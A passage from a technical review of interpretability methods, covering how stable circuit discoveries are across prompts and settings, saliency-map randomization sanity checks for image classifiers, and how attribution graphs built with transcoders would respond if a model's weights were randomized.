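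Broader descriptions of an explanation usually vary less by chance. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) gives an example from saliency maps for models that plan delivery routes. Across copies of a model trained from different seeds, the highest-scoring stop was the same only about half the time. The dominant family of features was the same 95% to 99% of the time for one type of model, but only about 63% of the time for others. Grouping features into supernodes could similarly make graphs more reproducible, though a group can also hide a real difference between its members.

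### Sampling other prompts

Component-level circuits usually combine scores from many prompts, so a different sample of prompts can change them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured the effects of single edges on single prompts. They used GPT-2 small and a standard task in which the model has to work out who receives something in a short story. For each edge, they replaced the signal it carried with the signal from an altered prompt and measured how much the output changed.

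Even these exact effects varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the average. Edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based estimate like the one used to find the judge circuits, varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the average. If the standard deviation equals the average, an edge's score averaged over 100 prompts still has an uncertainty of about 10%, which is enough to reorder edges near the cutoff.

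Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 random samples from each dataset, with replacement, and ran the whole procedure on each. They did this for three tasks and three models, the largest with about a billion parameters. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.79 when they generated new datasets of the same kind, so paraphrasing appeared to change circuits less than resampling.

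The comparison isn't quite fair. A sample drawn with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original examples and repeats others, so each circuit is based on less varied data. The average for paraphrases also covers only two of the three tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the sentences for the subject-verb agreement task.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. In one version of Llama-3.2-1B, one variant's circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with the median circuit on the task about recipients. But those circuits had nine and six edges, and they shared only one. All the circuits for that task and model were small, with 3 to 12 edges, and each gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the prompts. Because they explained the model poorly, their low overlap is weak evidence about how much good circuits would overlap.

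Circuits can be much more stable than this. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that distinguish people from things. A model should predict a person after "The victim was examined by the" and an object or event after "The victim was blinded by the". They used a refined version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients between the two prompts. In each of four models with up to four billion parameters, circuits from three samples of prompts had a Jaccard index between 0.8 and 1.0.

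Several choices probably helped the circuits agree. Each sample contained 500 pairs of prompts, all with the same sentence structure, and Punzo and colleagues kept only pairs that the model separated clearly and correctly. They also measured the model's preference over hundreds of nouns, which averages out differences between individual words. Their circuits were large enough to recover at least 85% of the effect, and for three of the models that required 7% to 13% of all edges. Chance overlap at that size is below 0.07, so it can't explain the agreement.

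Attribution graphs avoid the sampling problem because each describes one prompt, but the variation between prompts still appears as differences between graphs instead of uncertainty in an average. The high agreement on animacy doesn't show that any two of those prompts would have similar graphs.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Even a difference larger than the noise floor may not mean the model computed anything differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task whose rule never changes. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them.

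They extracted circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests edges one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. Five Pythia models, five conditions and three separate samples per condition gave 75 circuits. The table compares the circuits' edges within and between frequency bands. The last column shows how useful the edges specific to one condition were in the others.

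| Model size (parameters) | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Benefit of specific edges in other conditions, relative to their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands have an overlap index of 0.366, while two circuits for the same band have an index of only 0.385. The gap is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but most of the difference between circuits has nothing to do with frequency. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

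To calculate the last column, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in the condition the added edges came from and by 73 points in the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. The edges that seemed specialized were therefore useful for copying in general.

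They call this mismatch "phantom specialization" and attribute it to redundancy. When a model has two routes that can carry the same information, either can be removed as long as the other remains. ACDC removes whichever matters slightly less on the current sample, and then has to keep the other.

Redundancy also makes it risky to keep only the edges that every circuit shares. Different circuits can perform the same step of the computation by different routes, so this rule can discard the step. In the largest model, edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. Parekh's core also keeps only unanimous edges, but it compares prunings of one graph, which contains every route before pruning.

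In the largest model, transfer was less complete from common words to rare ones. Circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% accuracy on rare words, while circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this is because the circuits for rare words were larger. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, transfer was less complete from rare words to common ones in four of the five models.

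They also ran a test that doesn't depend on the circuits. They copied the model's internal state at the last word from one prompt to another, and checked whether the model then produced the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, even when the two prompts came from different bands. But the correct answer emerged in later layers for rare words than for common ones. "The same computation" here therefore means the same rule carried out with interchangeable internal states, though the answer may emerge at different layers.

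### Would a real difference show up?

To check that the test can give a negative result, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where circuits should not be interchangeable. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicates which rule applies. Under one rule, the model has to copy a word from the prompt, and under the other, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Two prompts that differ only in their first token can require different answers.

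Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, switching off the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, while switching off the MLPs impaired recall but not copying. This confirmed, before any circuit extraction, that these models used different parts for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, which is not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

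This control shows that the procedure can detect a clear separation between attention heads and MLPs in a small model built for the purpose, but not that it would detect two overlapping mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

The animacy circuits are a less artificial case. Punzo and colleagues removed the final "the" from their prompts and tested whether the models expected the name of a person or of a thing. Circuits extracted for this version had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 to 0.7 with the originals, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 between samples of the original task. The original circuits also performed worse than the new ones. On examples that the full models always got right, they were correct 69% to 89% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% for the new circuits. Since the original circuits still got most of these examples right, the two tasks seem to share part of a mechanism.

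### Parts of the model and features inside them

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and they acknowledge that they did not test the features inside those components. An edge between two components carries everything one sends to the other, which can be hundreds of features. A model could use one set of features for rare words and another for common words, send both through the same heads, and still pass every transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which one attention head kept its general role across prompt templates but carried different signals.

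Feature-level graphs could reveal such differences, but they may also introduce false differences of their own. Karl Li's experiments provide some evidence of this. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers, switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, features that became active or inactive accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the squared change in activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose activations fall smoothly to zero, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%. The TopK results show the jump at the threshold that the edge formula predicts, though Li produced it by intervening inside the model, not by changing the prompt.

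Li used two methods to predict which features would be active after an intervention. One allowed features to enter and leave the active set, and the other kept the original set. The first predicted the features far more accurately, with a median error of 0.12 compared with 0.74 on the main pair of SAEs. But when Li put the predicted features back into the model, the first method was worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb form would change. The entering and leaving features added up to a larger change than the one that occurred in the model. The result covers one task and one pair of SAEs, but it suggests that a long list of features that differ between two graphs can correspond to a modest change in the model.

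Transfer tests are also harder to design for features. A component such as an attention head is present on every prompt, so a researcher can test a circuit from one prompt on another by keeping its edges and disabling the rest. A feature that appears only in the first graph is often inactive on the second prompt, so keeping it or switching it off there would have no effect. To test whether it is equivalent to the feature it supposedly corresponds to, the researcher would have to artificially activate it at a normal level in that feature's place and check whether the later features and the answer stay the same. Birardi and Paulo made similar swaps between prompts, but they strongly amplified whole groups of features to change the answer.

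### What a sound test would need

A comparison between two prompts should use the same model, dictionary, pruning thresholds, node-matching rule and target. The target matters because graphs for different targets can differ greatly even on one prompt. If a paraphrase changes the model's most likely answer, the researcher can trace the original answer token in both graphs, but the second graph is then for a token the model would not have chosen. Discarding such paraphrases avoids this problem but favors wordings on which the model is consistent, so the study should report how many it discarded.

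The overlap between prompts then needs several other figures beside it:

- the overlap between graphs for one prompt under several plausible pruning settings, and the overlap expected by chance for graphs of that size
- the same comparison of prompts in at least one other dictionary
- a weighted overlap as well as the plain Jaccard index
- the share of each graph that comes from error nodes, because two graphs can agree closely on the small part that both explain
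- the change in the model's own activations, as in relative representation stability
- the overlap for a pair of prompts known to require different computations.

For circuits that combine many prompts, Méloux and colleagues recommend also resampling the data and reporting the average Jaccard index. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that appear in most of the extractions.

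These figures can't show whether two different graphs describe the same computation. That takes an intervention, and the result depends on which connections the intervention leaves intact. Many studies test a circuit by leaving all the outgoing connections of its components intact, including ones the circuit doesn't contain. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they left only those edges intact. A graph tested this way may seem to explain a behaviour that depends on connections outside it.

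Most of these checks would take little compute for attribution graphs. Extracting the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU hours, but tracing one attribution graph takes seconds or minutes, and Parekh's repeated pruning and comparison added only 0.19 seconds per graph. Training a second dictionary takes much more compute, but it only has to be done once per model.

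## Which saliency methods fail when the model's weights are randomized, and is the test sound?

The comparisons so far keep the model fixed and vary the prompt, the dictionary or the settings. A randomization test instead keeps the input fixed and randomizes the model's weights. If a saliency map looks the same afterward, it can't be showing what the model learned in training.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues designed these tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They point out that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, but its lines often fall on the object that the model recognized, so a viewer can easily mistake them for an explanation.

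### How the tests work

In cascading randomization, the researcher randomizes the weights of the output layer, then those of each layer below it in turn, until the whole network is random. After each step, the researcher recomputes the map for the same image. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. A second version of the test randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, to show how much the map depends on each layer.

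The third test changes the training data instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, this network does no better than guessing. If a saliency map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be explaining a link between images and labels, because the new network had no real link to learn.

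They compared maps using four measures:

- the rank correlation between the pixels' scores, with plus and minus signs kept
- the same correlation with the signs dropped
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches
- the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each part of the map.

To check what a low score looks like, they compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 images. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero.

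### Which methods passed

| Method | Result of cascading randomization |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Gradient times input | Picture still visible, but signed correlation near zero |
| Integrated gradients | Picture still visible, but signed correlation near zero |

Guided backpropagation works backwards from the output to the pixels, one layer at a time, like an ordinary gradient calculation, but it also sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. This gives a much sharper map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from Grad-CAM.

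In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation gave almost indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for a copy with entirely random weights.

A bug in the original code exaggerated the failure, however. It kept the maps for both guided methods identical when the early layers were randomized, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. In their own tests, the guided backpropagation map still didn't change when they randomized the last layer.

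The result for gradient times input depends on whether the similarity measure keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose an image has two black background pixels (value zero) and four pixels in a pen stroke. The trained network gives them scores of (0, 0, 2, 1, −1, −2), and the randomized network gives (0, 0, 1, −2, 2, −1). The rank correlation is zero with the signs kept and 0.5 with them dropped, because both maps then score the background zero and the stroke above zero. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect when they multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients.

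Training the model on shuffled labels gave results similar to randomizing its weights. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the new maps for legitimate ones.

Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues explain why using a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights applied to it at positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs from that of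 the surrounding pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes a related effect in SmoothGrad, whose maps for a randomized network look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

### Why guided backpropagation shows the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image in a random network with one layer of many filters. A filter is active only if it points in roughly the same direction as the patch of image it covers, so the average of many active random filters resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation produces a similar result because it adds up these filters with positive weights only.

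For example, take a patch with the values (1, 0). Of the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two are active on it. Suppose the network has two copies of each filter, one that raises the class score by its activation and one that lowers it by the same amount. Guided backpropagation discards the negative copies and gets (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is twice the original patch. The plain gradient includes the negative copies, so the filters cancel to (0, 0). With random weights the cancellation is imperfect, so the plain gradient leaves noise.

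The reconstruction works well in convolutional networks because each filter covers only a small patch. For 3 × 3 colour patches, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. When they connected every neuron to the whole image, even 70,000 neurons produced a worse reconstruction than 64 filters.

In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial, because the trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. But the same patches remain whichever class the map is supposed to explain. Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and randomized the rest. When the trained layers extended to the last convolutional block, randomizing the later layers hardly changed the map. Randomizing only the first layer made it blurry. The map therefore depends on some of the trained weights,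 but hardly on those that turn image features into a decision.

A saliency map can also stay stable when the network's answer changes. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

### Why later layers can stop mattering

Several other methods alter the backward calculation. Many of them pass a "relevance" score down from the output, and a common rule divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries whose columns each sum to 1. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of many non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples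 of the same vector.

Suppose a network has two neurons in each layer and that every layer uses the matrix

A = [0.7  0.4; 0.3  0.6]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Let the relevance start as (1, 0) when explaining class 1 and as (0, 1) when explaining class 2. The table shows what remains of the difference as the calculation moves down. Cosine similarity is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way.

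| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.999 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.9999 |

After four layers, the explanations for the two classes are almost the same, although they started with nothing in common. Each layer takes weighted averages of the current columns, and repeated averaging makes the columns more alike. The relevance vectors for both classes approach (0.571, 0.429), whatever the starting point. Randomizing the later layers would change only the starting point, so it would barely affect the map, except possibly its sign or overall scale. Any change in scale disappears when software rescales the map for display.

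Negative entries can prevent this convergence. The matrix [0.6  −0.8; 0.8  0.6] rotates every vector by the same angle, so two vectors at right angles stay at right angles after any number of layers. Sixt and colleagues found that plain gradients and gradient times input don't converge in this way.

They tested the prediction on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 by starting the backward calculation from pairs of random vectors. For nearly all the altered methods, the cosine similarity between the vectors in each pair rose to at least 0.99. Switching the target from the correct class to a random one also barely changed these methods' maps, with an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In one example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly the same.

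DeepLIFT was the only altered method that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the lack of negative values causes the problem.

The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because zeroing negative values at each step is not a matrix multiplication. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that covers both guided backpropagation and the relevance methods without requiring non-negative matrices.

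Sixt and colleagues suggest that these faults went unnoticed partly because most test images contain a single object. When there is nothing else to highlight, a map that is the same for every class still looks reasonable.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Single-object images can also make the randomization test misleading. On a handwritten digit, the correct map highlights the digit, but a random network's map might highlight it too because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps would then match even if the method depended fully on the weights. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks where a trained network should attend to something a random one would not single out.

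In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In a third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the randomization test in all three. For the espresso and baboon, its map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both pictures.

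These results are compatible with those of Nie and Sixt and their colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, so the trained and random versions differed in their early layers, which guided backpropagation depends on. A network that has learned to classify the espresso may filter out the baboon before the final layers. But Yona and Greenfeld's experiments don't show that the map would change if only the last layer changed, and their published evidence is mainly example maps rather than scores over many images.

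The type of input also matters. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Inception and to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ran the method with and without its final step, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the reference.

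On images, multiplying by the input kept the picture visible after randomization, and omitting this step roughly halved the SSIM. On text, the maps changed with or without the multiplication, and the median cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero. A token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the sum retains little information about the input. By contrast, a black pixel scores zero under any weights if the reference image is also black.

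Part of this contrast comes from Kokhlikyan and colleagues using SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation for both, the typical value fell to about zero. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had similarly argued, in a reply to an early version of the original study, that integrated gradients does respond to the weights when the signs are kept.

### Noise can pass and a faithful map can score badly

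*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between randomization tests and occlusion tests. The occlusion test covered the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches, one after another, and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several relevance methods did much better on it than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation did much worse than those three under randomization.

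One reason is that SSIM rewards noise. Part of its formula for two patches A and B is

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two identical patches give 2.01/2.01 = 1, while two unrelated noise patches give 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Lower is better in a randomization test, so a method that returned pure noise would get an almost perfect score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them to do well. A researcher can't tell from the score alone how much of the change came from the weights and how much from noise.

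The second reason is that randomizing from the output down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a correct map should leave it dark both before and after randomization. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), the early version of Adebayo and colleagues' study, conjectured that low-level features dominate these maps.

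Strong activations also tend to remain important after the weights are randomized. Suppose two groups with the same number of neurons feed into a neuron with random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Binder and colleagues prove that when the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. The random weights change the output, but the same regions of the image still supply most of it.

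Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The map hardly changed either, as one would expect of a faithful explanation when the model's behaviour stays nearly the same.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a map but should not be used to rank methods. Their argument is strong because it follows from the formula and the structure of the networks. Their occlusion results are weaker evidence that guided backpropagation is a good explanation, because on a photograph with one main object, a map that outlines the object could score well whichever class it was meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues also cite a removal test called ROAR, which retrains the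 network after deleting the highest-scoring pixels. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse on ROAR than a random choice of pixels.

### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) responds to these criticisms with two changes to the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of using a similarity measure, on the reasoning that a model with no learned structure should give a less orderly map.

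The second change avoids SSIM's bias toward noise, and the lower layers can't preserve the original pattern because no trained layers remain. But a rise in complexity is still indirect evidence, because it shows that the map has become more disordered, not that the original map was correct. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reported that the two variants made the results more reliable.

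Researchers also still use the original procedure. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomization to a new vision transformer and reports that its maps change greatly.

### What a pass or a fail can show

Failing the test is strong evidence against a method if the randomization clearly changed the model's output and a correct explanation would also have to change. The last layer gives the clearest case because it converts the network's features into class scores. If a map stays the same when that layer is randomized, it can't show why the network chose one class over another. Comparing the maps for different classes tests much the same thing without changing the weights, so it avoids the objection that a partly randomized model is unlike any model in use.

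A map that fails this way can still be useful. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where small local details are signs of the disease and a map that depends only on the early layers may be enough. But such a map would not help someone find out how a classifier uses those details.

Without those two conditions, a failed test is ambiguous. The model may have kept most of its behaviour, the task may have had only one sensible part of the input to highlight, or the similarity measure may have ignored the signs of the attributions. Researchers can check for the first by reporting how much the model's outputs changed at each randomization step.

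Passing the test shows much less than failing it. The textbook calls the check a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A method could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise. Its maps would explain nothing, but any change of weights would produce an entirely different map, so the method would pass every version of the test based on similarity.

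Methods can also be modified to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all possible labels and uses the comparison to set some pixels' scores to zero. With this change, gradient times input and one relevance method passed, but the paper claims only that the change may improve the maps.

In tasks like Yona and Greenfeld's, the researcher knows which part of the image determines the label, so they can test whether a map is correct as well as whether it changes. A map that highlights the baboon when the label depends on the espresso is wrong, no matter how much it changes when the weights are randomized. But a method that succeeds on such a task may still produce incorrect maps for ordinary photographs, where nobody knows in advance what the network relied on.

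## Would an attribution graph reveal that the model's weights had been randomized?

A feature-level attribution graph depends on both a dictionary and the model's weights, so a researcher can run three randomization tests on it.

| Test | Model | Dictionary | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept dictionary | Randomized | The one trained on the original model | Does the graph depend on the model's weights once the features are fixed? |
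| New dictionary | Randomized | Trained on the randomized model | Can the whole procedure give a convincing explanation of a model that has learned nothing? |
| Random dictionary | Trained | Partly or wholly random | Does it matter which features the dictionary learned? |

The kept-dictionary test is the closest to what Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers. It describes a random model with another model's features. Researchers do a milder version of this whenever they keep using a dictionary after the model has had further training, so the test is less artificial than it may seem.

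Nobody seems to have published any of these tests for whole attribution graphs. But the edge formula is enough to predict much of what would happen in the test that keeps the dictionary, and researchers have run versions of the other two tests on SAEs.

### Randomizing one MLP

The following result is derived from the formula, not from an experiment. Suppose a researcher randomizes the MLP in layer 5, leaves the rest of the model alone, and traces the same prompt with the same transcoders. The layer-5 transcoder reads the MLP's input, which doesn't depend on that MLP's weights, so all features in layers 1 to 5 keep their activations. The attention patterns and normalization denominators up to this point also stay the same, and so do all the edges between these features.

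The layer-5 features also keep adding their decoder vectors to the residual stream, as though the MLP still had its trained weights. The error node makes up the difference, because it equals the MLP's actual output minus the features' reconstruction.

For example, suppose two layer-5 features are active. Feature P has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (0.6, 0.4), and feature Q has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of (0.2, −0.4). Their reconstruction is (1.4, 0.4). The trained MLP's output is (1.5, 0.5), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). The random MLP's output is (−0.8, 1.0), so the error becomes (−2.2, 0.6). A feature in layer 6 reads the result with an encoder vector of (0.5, 0.5) and also receives 0.3 from a token. The table assumes the normalization stays the same.

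| | Trained MLP | Random MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from P | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Edge from Q | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Edge from the token | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Edge from the error node | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Pre-activation of the layer-6 feature | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| MLP's actual contribution to it | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Error's share of the input (ignoring signs) | 7% | 36% |

If the layer-6 feature has a threshold below 0.4, it stays in the graph, and every edge between readable nodes is unchanged. The graph still has an edge of 1.0 from P, although the MLP now contributes almost nothing.

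The error node is the only part of the graph that depends directly on the new output, so its share is the main warning sign. This sign should usually be strong, because the error has to cancel the old reconstruction as well as supply the new output. Unrelated vectors in many dimensions are roughly at right angles, so if the random output is as long as the reconstruction, the squared error is about 200% of the squared output. By comparison, the largest dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained had normalized errors of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

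A reader could still miss the warning, because normal graphs contain errors too. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. One of their example graphs, from a trained model, scored 0.80, so error nodes supplied a fifth of that input. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams account for. Someone who saw only a simplified diagram might see no difference after the weights were randomized.

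The graphs that Dunefsky and colleagues built had no error nodes, so their edges add up to the target's value only if the transcoder's error is zero. In the example, the visible edges would add up to 1.2 with either MLP, and a reader would notice something wrong only by comparing this sum with the actual pre-activation of 0.4.

### Above and below the randomized layer

Features above the randomized MLP receive a different residual stream, so their activations change, as do the attention patterns and normalization denominators in those layers. The later transcoders also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so their errors will probably grow, as they did for the malware request in scrambled letters.

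How much the graph changes depends on which layer the researcher randomizes. Cascading randomization starts at the output end. Randomizing the last MLP leaves every feature's activation and every edge between features unchanged. Only the logits, the last error node and the final normalization change, though these changes can alter the influence scores and therefore the pruned graph.

Most of this is correct behaviour, although it resembles the failure of guided backpropagation. The model's computation below the last MLP hasn't changed, so a correct explanation of that part shouldn't change either. Only the edges that still include the old MLP's output are wrong. With per-layer transcoders, these edges come only from features in the randomized layer, but with a cross-layer transcoder they can also come from any earlier feature, because each feature contributes to the MLP outputs of all later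 layers.

Cross-layer graphs should therefore be less sensitive to randomization. For one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built with per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. If someone randomized an MLP in the middle of the model, the per-layer features above it could weaken or disappear, but the layer-1 features would keep their activations and still feed the later layers directly.

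An intervention could detect the randomization even if the reader overlooked the error node, but only if it tests more than one step. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when an experimenter changes a feature, its direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to match the graph, because the effect and the graph's edge both come from the same decoder and encoder vectors. In the example, removing P's contribution lowers the layer-6 feature by 1.0 whether the MLP is trained or random.

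Suppose instead that the experimenter suppresses an earlier feature that activates P. P's activation falls in both models. The trained MLP should then write less along P's decoder vector, which lowers the layer-6 feature's activation. The random MLP was not trained to respond this way, so the prediction would usually fail in the randomized model.

Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with how much the second changed when they switched off the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts. These comparisons mix direct and indirect effects. Repeating them on a model whose MLP weights had been randomized would show how much of the 0.72 comes from effects that are almost certain to match.

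### Which weights enter the edges directly

Other weights affect the graph by different routes.

| Randomized weights | Direct effect on the graph |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Change the edges from tokens |
| Query and key weights of an attention head | Change the attention pattern, which scales the edges through that head |
| Value and output weights of an attention head | Change the virtual weights of edges through that head |
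| MLP weights | Change that layer's error node |
| Unembedding, which converts the final vector into logits | Change the edges to the logits |

All of these except the unembedding also change the activations of later features. The unembedding is the nearest equivalent of an image classifier's final layer, and it is used directly in computing the edges to the logits. An attribution graph should therefore pass the randomization test for that layer, which is the version that gives the clearest evidence against guided backpropagation.

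An attention head's query and key weights determine where it attends, and its value and output weights determine what it copies from there. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2, and a head attends to that feature's position with a weight of 0.5. The head's value and output weights transform the feature's decoder vector, and the result has a dot product of 0.6 with the target feature's encoder vector. The edge weight is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Randomizing the value and output weights would probably bring the dot product, and so the edge weight, close to zero.

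Random query and key weights might instead reduce the attention weight to 0.25. The edge would halve to 0.3, but the graph would not show why. If the new weights happened to produce the same attention pattern on this prompt, the graph would not change.

Some summaries of a model's features depend even less on its weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the part of a transcoder attribution that doesn't depend on the input uses only the transcoder's weights. A map of feature connections across all prompts, built from this part alone, would stay the same if someone randomized the entire model but left the transcoder unchanged. Such a map reflects the model only because the transcoder was trained on it.

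Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections in these maps join features that never activate together, so the connections have no effect in practice. They corrected for this by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active at once. The corrected map would change if the model were randomized, since these frequencies come from running the model. But as *Circuit Insights* points out, the corrected map also depends on the text used to measure the frequencies.

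Graphs made of neurons, such as those in *ADAG*, avoid the problem because they don't replace the MLP with a dictionary trained before the randomization. Randomizing an MLP changes its neurons' activations and the edges to and from them.

### Does freezing the gradient cause the same failure?

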